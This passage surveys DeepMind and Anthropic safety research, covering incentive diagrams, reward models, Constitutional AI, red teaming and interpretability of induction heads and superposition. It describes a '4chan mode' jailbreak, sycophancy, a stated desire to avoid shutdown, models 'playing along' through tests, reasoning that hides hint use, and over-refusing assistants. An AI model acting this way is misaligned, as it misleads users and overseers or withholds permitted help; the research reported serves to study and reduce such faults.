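DeepMind did not release Sparrow. Irving told VentureBeat (*Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*) that it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". He also said that DeepMind's researchers could not be the only people deciding the rules. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health, doubted that fixed rules would cope with rare cases or changing norms, and preferred a system that learned and adjusted its rules. Irving's answer was a hierarchy, with broad rules at the top and much more detail about particular cases beneath them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, DeepMind already had a comparable research system that it considered unready for the public.

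### Incentives and the definition of an agent

In their most theoretical safety work, DeepMind researchers studied whether designers could predict a system's bad behaviour before training it. Their main tool was the *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of what affects what, with special symbols for an agent's decisions and for what it is trying to maximise.

One example from Krakovna and colleagues that fits such a diagram well is a system that gives drivers directions and tries to satisfy them. The diagram needs three boxes, for the advice, the driver's preferred destination and the driver's satisfaction. One arrow runs from the advice straight to satisfaction, because good directions please people. Another runs from the advice to the preferred destination, and a third from there to satisfaction. The system can therefore raise its score either by giving good directions or by nudging the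 driver towards places that are easier to reach.

By 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind had worked out the general rule that an agent may have an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows in a causal diagram leads from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. A designer could break the chain, and so remove the bad incentive, by scoring the advice against the destination the driver originally chose. But a driver might change their mind for good reasons, and the system would have no incentive to help them reach the new destination. Kenton and colleagues noted that the known ways to stop a system from tampering with its feedback either required reasoning that was impractical to carry out or limited people's ability to correct a mistaken reward.

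A more basic weakness of the diagrams was that the person drawing one had to decide which part of a system was the agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that goes right to get cheese would go left if it had learned that the floor was tilted so that going right took it away from the cheese. A ball rolling to the right would not change course because of where the cheese was. The researchers used this definition to develop a procedure for finding the agents in a system by experimenting on it.

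This clearly defines a word that safety researchers often use loosely. Applying it to a large language model is much harder, because someone must first choose which variables to include and then work out how the model would have behaved if it had been trained differently. The theory is more useful for finding flaws in a proposed design than for certifying that a finished system is safe.

### Checking reasoning and looking inside models

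DeepMind also tested whether people should judge an AI's answers or the reasoning behind them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often solutions with the right answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. They cared about the second measure because answers are easy to check, while faulty reasoning behind a correct answer can go unnoticed.

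| Training | How the final solution was chosen from 96 attempts | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for correct answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
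| Imitated human solutions, then optimized against an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitated human solutions, then optimized against a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded only for correct answers got nearly as many right as models trained to imitate human solutions, but their reasoning was much worse. This supports the worry that a system judged only on results may get them in ways people wouldn't accept.

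The last two rows were more surprising, because the process reward model worked no better than the outcome reward model, even though people had marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions for it. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's scores matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on. They warned that this might be specific to these problems. The reasoning figures are also noisy, since the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8% depending on whether both human judges or only one had to spot the mistake.

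This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's later result in favour of process supervision. OpenAI used competition problems, which are harder and involve longer arguments, so knowing only that the answer was wrong is less help in finding the mistake.

People can check only the reasoning that a model writes down, which is one reason researchers also study its internals. They usually can't check their findings against a known answer, because nobody knows how the trained network really works. Lindner and colleagues (2023) addressed this with *Tracr*, a tool that turns short human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their programs did tasks such as counting words, sorting a list and checking whether brackets matched. Researchers could then test whether an interpretability method recovered the known program. Passing that test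 is encouraging, but networks that learn from data are usually much messier than compiled ones.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum and colleagues (2023) examined Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies of this kind had used much smaller models. They studied a narrow skill: how the model finds the right letter in a multiple-choice question with options labelled A to D, supposing it knows which option is right. Chinchilla has 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The researchers changed the activity of individual parts of the model to see which affected the answer. They traced the last stage of the process to a small set of parts, including heads that picked out the correct letter.

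The standard methods therefore worked on a large model, but the explanation was incomplete. Some of the heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "the third item", but this accounted for only part of what they did when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters. A team of specialists had to do a good deal of work to partly explain one step of a multiple-choice test, so anyone hoping to check a whole model for deceptive plans in this way had reason to be discouraged.

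### What the researchers believed in August 2022

The researchers' views about the danger help explain this spread of projects. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, published a list of 43 arguments that AGI would probably kill everyone. Krakovna asked her colleagues what they thought of each, and eight people's answers appear in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Its summary lists the nine arguments with the most agreement, the four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the group, and omits the other 14.

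The group mostly agreed with nine claims, including that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could easily take over and that there is no reliable way to calculate whether an output is aligned. They also mostly agreed that training a system on a simple goal does not necessarily make it pursue that goal, and that a system that strongly pursues a goal will tend to resist correction.

The DeepMind researchers disagreed most with Yudkowsky's account of what human survival would require. He thought someone would need to use an aligned AGI for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops anybody else from building a dangerous one. Most preferred to think about regulation, cooperation between companies and AI that helps people coordinate. They also rejected his claim that a surviving world would already have a plan.

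The arguments that the respondents disagreed about are the most relevant to their research. Yudkowsky argued that many alignment problems would not appear until AI was already dangerous. If he was right, much of DeepMind's experimental work would be of limited use. One respondent mostly agreed with him, another mostly disagreed, and a third said that researchers could look for examples, such as goal misgeneralization, in weaker systems. They also disagreed about whether anyone could control or verify what goes on inside a system, and two of them hoped interpretability would help.

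The eight respondents made up perhaps a third of DeepMind's two alignment teams, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Krakovna also noted that people often agreed with a statement but not with its implications for risk. The nine points of agreement therefore don't mean that the group shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. When a reader asked whether the team could stop a dangerous project, a member replied that the team could make recommendations but had no power to shut projects down. The member thought that good relationships with decision-makers could still achieve a lot.

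### Which lines of work lasted

The survey ended with research suggestions, including process-based feedback, interpretability, better monitoring of what models can do, and cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI. In a later comment on *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, Krakovna wrote that the team was working on basically all of them. She had become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation. She also thought that language models showed surprisingly little tendency to pursue goals, given their level of ability, and that their capacity to deceive had so far lagged a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research.

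In August 2024 DeepMind's safety researchers described their main bets of the previous year and a half as helping people oversee AI, testing for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability. Research on causal incentives continued on a smaller scale, partly with outside collaborators. The interpretability researchers had moved from tracing individual circuits to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into simpler pieces. In March 2025 they gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after simpler tools did better at spotting harmful requests. The oversight work followed most directly from the earlier papers. Kenton and colleagues had discussed debate in 2021 mainly as a proposal, and by 2024 DeepMind was testing it with language models.

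## Anthropic's research on training and testing language models

Anthropic's papers on training and testing nearly all dealt with a text-based assistant, usually in versions of up to 52 billion parameters, while DeepMind's safety researchers studied everything from grid games to large language models. From 2021 to 2023, each Anthropic paper tended to reuse the models, data or methods of earlier ones. This saved a lot of work, but a fault in the early data could spread to later results.

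### An assistant made from a prompt

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues aimed for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant should ask for missing details and suggest a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and should not imply that it can do things it can't, such as booking a flight. The researchers expected these aims to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful.

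Anthropic's first method needed no human feedback. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totalling about 4,600 words, and placed them before the user's input as a prompt. None of the conversations included a refusal, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. The prompt also made the output less toxic by an automated measure, especially in larger models. It made small models worse at writing code but improved the two largest.

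A long prompt takes up space and computing time, so the researchers also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. They minimised this loss:

loss = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p(X))

C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model's prediction with the prompt, and p is the new model's prediction without it. KL is the measure of distance between two models also used in RLHF.

One result was a bad sign for human supervision. Contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally good and suspected that the contractors, who had brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly, couldn't see the difference.

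### Helpful or harmless

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, moved on to RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT. They paid workers to have two kinds of conversation with the assistant. In one, workers asked for help and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In the other, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply. The first batch, collected with the prompt-based assistant, produced about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harmlessness.

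Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. Good advice on robbing a bank, for example, helps the person asking but harms others. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one aim did much worse than chance on comparisons for the other. Reward models trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger ones did better.

The conflict also appeared in the assistant's behaviour. Some early versions recommended therapy if a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. Workers always picked the worse reply to a harmful request, so the model learned what to avoid but not what a good reply looked like. A flat refusal was easy to learn and scored well. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. Using more helpfulness prompts in training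 partly solved the problem.

Anthropic's researchers were more positive about the alignment tax, the loss of ability that OpenAI had seen in InstructGPT. RLHF made small models worse at standard tests, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better without worked examples and about as well with them. RLHF also slightly improved large models that had already received extra training on code. This is a good argument against studying alignment only on small models, because their results did not hold for the larger ones. The findings don't quite contradict OpenAI's, though, because Anthropic's tests did not include the ones on which InstructGPT's losses had persisted.

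Workers preferred the assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against making much of this because the writers had asked many "softball questions". When Bai and colleagues asked the model whether five is greater than seven, it answered yes. After they objected, it gave a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

The human judgements were also noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's work on summaries. Workers rarely checked facts and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In one test, a reward model scored a polished explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer penalises a model's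 errors properly once they are subtle enough, and expected that honesty would require other methods.

### Attacks by paid workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) studied the harmful conversations separately, analysing 38,961 attacks by 324 American workers. The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which one they had been given. The types were a plain language model, one with the 14-conversation prompt, one that wrote 16 replies and showed the two that a reward model rated least harmful, and one trained with RLHF. Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

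According to the reward model's scores, RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other kinds of model did not. Choosing from 16 replies gave strong protection at every size, but apparently because the model kept evading the question. The prompt made no clear difference, although it had reduced toxicity in the 2021 tests. Those tests used a fixed list of text openings, which is an easier test than attacks by people who adapt to the model's replies.

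The main finding calls for some caution because RLHF had trained the models to score well with the same reward model that Anthropic then used to measure their harmlessness. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size. Given the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured at OpenAI, the workers' ratings deserve at least as much attention as the reward model's scores.

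But those ratings were unreliable too. Reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Their agreement with the original workers was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. It was also unclear whether the workers could tell bomb instructions that would work from ones that wouldn't.

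Ganguli and colleagues also knew that their collection of attacks was incomplete. About 50 people had made roughly 80% of them, and none had asked for malicious computer code. Anthropic's staff found that they could get offensive text from the RLHF model by asking it to go into "4chan mode", after the internet forum. The published data contained no attacks of this kind. A low success rate among paid workers is therefore weak evidence of what a determined user could do. Anthropic published the attacks so that others could study them, but accepted that somebody could use them to train a more harmful model.

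### Whether a model knows what it knows

An honest model must recognise when it might be wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first tested *calibration*. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives answers with 70% confidence. Their 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the lettered options. Replacing an option with "none of the above" made its accuracy and calibration much worse.

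They then had the model answer a question and estimate the probability that its own answer was true. Answers that it rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Its estimates on short questions were better when it could first see five of its attempts. As models got larger, they improved faster at judging answers than at producing them, which is encouraging for efforts to use AI to check AI.

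Kadavath and colleagues trained the model on a harder task, predicting from a trivia question alone how often it would answer correctly. To set the target for each question, they had the model answer it 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the target was 20/30, or 0.67. The table gives the probability that the model assigned a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it couldn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

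| Questions | After training on trivia only | After training on every type except school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Learning to predict its own success on trivia helped the model only a little with stories and school maths. It may also have learned which questions are hard for anybody, rather than which ones it could answer. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly able models trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's.

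RLHF badly distorted the models' confidence, but a single adjustment that flattened their probabilities mostly corrected this on three tests. Later work found that models were inconsistent in recognizing what they knew. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly identified lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but claimed ignorance when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another, it admitted ignorance when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when the question began with those words. Further training made the model consistent in both examples.

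### Constitutional AI

By late 2022 Anthropic had collected thousands of attacks on language models and had some evidence that large models could judge answers with reasonably well-calibrated confidence. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used both to train a harmless assistant, replacing human judgements of which replies were harmful with a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

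Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Training on this prompt goes as follows:

1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers the request, and recommends an app (a made-up one called VeryEasyHack). The researchers then tell it to list the ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. It writes a critique, pointing out that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be against the law.
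2. They tell it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content. The new reply advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model repeats the critique and revision up to four times, each time with a principle drawn at random from 16.
3. They take a language model that has had no assistant training and train it to imitate the revised replies. They mix in ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.
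4. This new model writes two replies to the wifi request. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say, and picks A or B. These choices become the preference data for harmlessness.
5. A reward model learns from the AI's choices about harmlessness and from people's choices about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then follows, exactly as in RLHF.

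In the fourth step, the researchers kept the strength of the AI's preference as well as its choice. If P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities it gives to the two letters, the training target is:

p = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If P(A) is 0.6 and P(B) is 0.2, then p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The reward model should learn to score reply A about 1.1 points above B, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. Training on these probabilities worked much better than simply recording A as the winner, presumably because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated. When the AI reasoned in writing before choosing, it became almost certain every time, so the researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

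| | Anthropic's earlier RLHF | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judges of helpfulness | People | People |
| Judges of harmlessness | People | A model using written principles |
| Training before reinforcement learning | None in the versions compared | Imitation of revised replies |
| Usual reply to a harmful request | Often a stock refusal | A refusal with reasons |
| To change what counts as harmful | Collect new human judgements | Rewrite the principles |

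The list of principles was short, but the training used a lot of data. People had written 42,496 of the attack prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The AI judged one pair of replies to each prompt, and people supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. People therefore still did much of the work, but none of them labelled replies as harmful for this training.

Workers then made 8,135 comparisons of harmlessness and 10,274 of helpfulness among 24 versions of the models. They found the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the RLHF models, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The new models almost never dodged a question, which fixed much of the problem in the April study.

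The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF, however. The researchers now told workers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the RLHF models had learned from older judgements that probably rewarded evasion. Some of Constitutional AI's advantage may therefore come from a better description of what Anthropic wanted. New human judgements under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap, but the paper didn't test this. Constitutional AI still has a practical advantage, because researchers can change a principle without paying people to label everything again.

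The critiques were often wrong. In an example about shoplifting, the model wrote that the reply should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. In the next critique, it wrote that talk of the law might be too intense for young children, though nothing suggested that the user was a child. The revised replies were still usually less harmful than the originals, and large models did almost as well without the critique step. It is therefore doubtful that the critiques explain the improvement. Bai and colleagues kept the step partly because they hoped it would make the model's reasoning more transparent.

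Bai and colleagues also found that too much training made the assistant harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to attacks. AI feedback can be overoptimized just as human feedback can, and it also has the faults of the model that gives it. If that model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, the assistant can learn to cause it without losing reward, and with fewer people reading the replies, the harm is more likely to go unnoticed. Bai and colleagues acknowledged the danger that developers might release systems that people had hardly observed.

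Anthropic's evidence that AI could judge replies came from a test of 438 pairs of replies that its own staff had written and ranked. Large models did nearly as well on it as a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human judgements. This was enough to justify trying the method, but Anthropic had chosen the principles, trained the judge and written the test itself. A year later, in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) told US senators that Constitutional AI was promising but that much work remained to make such techniques reliable for human-level systems.

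In February 2023 Anthropic published *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues), which tested whether models would produce less harmful output when told to. In three experiments on harms such as stereotyping and discrimination, models with at least 22 billion parameters could do this, and they generally got better at it with size and more RLHF. The researchers thought this was because the models could follow instructions and had learned complex ideas such as bias from text.

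Others have questioned both the threshold and the explanation. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from tests of models' behaviour and internal activity that the models are neither morally sensitive nor good at using outside feedback. A model may still give a less biased answer when asked for one, but if it can't tell by itself which answers are biased, a method that relies on AI to find harm has a weak foundation.

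### When the model knows more than its supervisor

People find it harder to judge an answer in a field they don't know than to judge whether a reply is rude. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested an experimental design called *sandwiching*, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The model must know more than the participants but do worse than experts. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model without help from doctors or textbooks, and doctors would check the advice only at the end. This puts the participants in the position everyone might be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can find their mistakes.

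The actual experiment was simpler. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams (the MMLU test) or about a story of around 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to read. They could chat with Anthropic's assistant, knowing that it made mistakes, but couldn't retrain it. An existing answer key replaced the experts.

With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. They could ask it the same question several times, look for contradictions and apply their own judgement.

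Each result comes from only four people. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring too high unaided, with 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. The others averaged 57% and 49%. The exclusions were reasonable because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including the two would have raised the unaided averages by about five and eight points, which is not enough to rule out a real gain.

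A more serious limit is that the assistant wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A stronger system might make consistent, persuasive errors that asking the same question again wouldn't expose. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that oversight methods are hard to verify because they are meant for tasks that people struggle to judge. It also asks what a supervisor should do if a system trained this way seems to be misbehaving. Sandwiching can find methods that fail, but it can't guarantee that the ones that succeed will also work on a model that experts can't check.

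### Flattery, stated reasons and training data

In December 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Ethan Perez, who had earlier worked on DeepMind's automated red teaming, used language models to write tests. They produced 154 sets of questions, far more than a small team could write by hand, and human reviewers agreed with at least 90% of the labels. In some questions, a user described their background and views, then asked for the model's opinion. The largest models tended to give the opinion the user would like, which is known as *sycophancy*. RLHF didn't remove it, and some RLHF models also expressed a stronger wish not to be shut down. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists sycophancy and "a stated desire for power" among the ways in which AI had departed from its makers' intentions. The word "stated" matters because a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a system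 would do if it had the chance.

In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to human feedback. They found it in five assistants from several companies, so it wasn't specific to Anthropic's training. In the helpfulness comparisons from the April 2022 study, replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. RLHF had thus rewarded the assistant for agreeing with people, and Constitutional AI used the same kind of human data for helpfulness. The problem persisted in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

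A supervisor might hope to catch such faults by reading a model's explanation of its reasoning. In July 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they write out. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after an error is added to its argument, the argument probably didn't produce the answer. The results varied a lot between tasks, and on most of them larger models relied less on what they had written. This weakens the case for using written critiques to learn how a model makes decisions. In 2025, Anthropic put hints in questions for newer models that reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it used one.

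Another way to explain an answer is to find the training text behind it. Kaplan described this work to the senators as a way to understand where surprising behaviour, including apparent self-preservation and deception, comes from. In August 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used *influence functions*, which estimate how an output would change if a given passage counted slightly more in training:

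influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

∇L is the direction in which the passage's training loss increases fastest as the model's parameters change, ∇f is the corresponding direction for the output being studied, and H describes the curvature of the loss. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 52 billion rows and columns, so the researchers had to approximate it.

In small models, the most influential training passages often just shared words with the output. In larger models, they were more often related in meaning. But the influence nearly vanished when the key phrases came in the opposite order, so a passage that named a person and then their achievement had little influence on the answer to a question that began with the achievement. The models had generalized beyond copying, but less than a person who had read the same sentence would expect. Influence functions can suggest which texts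 a behaviour came from, but they don't explain what the network does with those texts.

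## Anthropic's research on how neural networks work inside

A model's answers and written reasoning are not reliable guides to how it works, so Anthropic also studied its internal parts directly. Olah had led this kind of research at OpenAI and continued it at Anthropic.

In March 2023 Anthropic explained why it was making a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability. If its other methods worked, it expected its models to pass even very hard tests, including ones that tempted them to misbehave. But a model that was only "playing along" would pass too, a problem that Shah and colleagues had raised at DeepMind. Anthropic thought that telling such a model from an aligned one was nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It hoped eventually to check models for faults in something like the way programmers review code.

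Such a tool would therefore be valuable, but that doesn't show that anyone could build it. Anthropic first studied networks far too small to be capable of deception.

### Transformers with one or two layers

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while networks of artificial neurons called MLPs process each token's numbers separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with attention heads followed by an MLP.

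Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They wrote the work of an attention head in a form that separates where it looks from what it copies:

output at token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (W_O W_V) · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of numbers for token j, and Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention the head gives to token j when processing token i. The product W_O W_V determines what the head copies from token j, while two other sets of parameters determine A. The researchers could therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies, and read much of its behaviour directly from its parameters.

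A one-layer model turned out to resemble a huge table of word associations. Part of the table records which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each attention head adds associations between three tokens. If "keep" appeared earlier and the current word is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind". In one model, 10 of the 12 heads did a significant amount of copying.

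The analysis also explained why an attention head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote the mistaken phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how much the head attends to "keep", and what the head then copies depends on "keep" alone. The mistake is trivial, but it would be hard to explain from the model's output.

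Elhage and colleagues felt they fully understood the algorithm of a one-layer model. However, with about 50,000 possible tokens, the table of what a single head copies has 2.5 billion entries, far too many for a person to keep in mind. The model also left out MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of a normal transformer's parameters. Since many heads interact with those layers, the method could explain less than a third of a full model.

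### Induction heads

Two layers allow attention heads to work together, and the small models used this mainly to form *induction heads*. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever came next then will come next again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in the first layer prepares the text by attaching to each token a note of the one before it:

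| Position | Token | Note of the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | none |
| 2 | cat | The |
| 3 | sat | cat |
| 4 | on | sat |
| 5 | the | on |
| 6 | mat | the |
| 7 | . | mat |
| 8 | The | . |
| 9 | cat | The |

At position 9 the current token is "cat", so the induction head, in the second layer, looks for a position where the first layer recorded "cat" as the preceding token. It finds position 3, where the token is "sat", and raises the probability of "sat". After the model outputs "sat", the head finds that word recorded at position 4 and raises the probability of "on". A one-layer model can't do this because the preceding tokens must be recorded before a head can search for them. The mechanism also works on repeated strings of random tokens, so it must be following a rule rather than recalling common phrases.

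Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most *in-context learning* in models of any size. In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, as when GPT-3 picks up a task from examples. They measured it by comparing how well a model predicted the 500th and 50th tokens of a passage. The difference was under 0.15 at first, but rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training and then stayed there. On this logarithmic scale, 0.4 means the model gave the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never formed them, and their in-context learning never improved much.

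The researchers tested whether this was more than a coincidence by altering the design of some models so that a single layer was enough to form an induction head. One-layer models then showed the same jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times and found that nearly all in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from induction heads.

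The evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning is strong for small models but only suggestive for large ones. Olsson and colleagues didn't switch off heads in their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. For these models they had only about 15 snapshots from training, in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved at roughly the same time. They acknowledged that this might simply be when a model learns to combine its layers, which could produce induction heads along with other, equally important mechanisms. However, one induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence, so these heads can do more than literal copying.

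The sudden change also concerned the researchers because a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly. Work on how induction heads form continues, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer contexts delay them.

### More features than neurons

Individual neurons are a natural starting point for understanding MLP layers, but often a neuron does not respond to one clear thing. For example, one well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

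*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested a possible explanation, called *superposition*. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, such as text being in Arabic. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns of activity across several neurons, with one pattern for each feature.

The smallest example stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in one number, h:

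h = x₁ − x₂

The network then recovers the first feature as max(0, h) and the second as max(0, −h). If only the first is present, h is 1 and the network correctly recovers 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and it correctly recovers 0 and 1. If both are present, h is 0 and it loses both. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, they occur together in only 0.01%, so sharing the number causes far fewer mistakes than ignoring one feature, which would cause a mistake in 1% of inputs.

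Small networks learned arrangements like this in training. Given five features and room for two, a network stored only the two most important if the features were always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Networks could also do simple calculations on features stored this way.

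Superposition is a problem for safety because it makes it harder to show that a model would never deliberately deceive people, which Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to do. They thought the most promising way was to list all of the model's features, but nobody can do that by going through the neurons if the features overlap. A simple detector for deception could also respond to an unrelated feature with a similar pattern. The experiments showed that superposition can happen, but in tiny networks with artificial data designed to have rare features. The researchers called it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

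### Dictionary learning

Anthropic tried to prevent mixed meanings by building models without superposition, but even when only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons still had mixed meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with an example of four equally common features, each followed by a different token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average loss is ¾ × log 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with the mixed meaning.

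The researchers turned to *dictionary learning*, which searches for features in a model after training. They took a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, and recorded the neurons' activity at 8 billion points in text. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each record from a few entries in a larger dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

x is the activity of the 512 neurons and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and the f in front of it is how strongly that pattern is present. If x̂ is the rebuilt activity, training minimises:

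loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Most of the f values are therefore zero for any one token, and the researchers hoped that each feature would have a single meaning. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096, or eight per neuron.

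One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which shows that the model had been using it. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Unexpectedly, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, one of which responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text.

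To find out whether most features were this clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored each out of 14 for how confident, specific and consistent an explanation he could find. He looked at weak activity as well as strong, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one when it is most active. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented.

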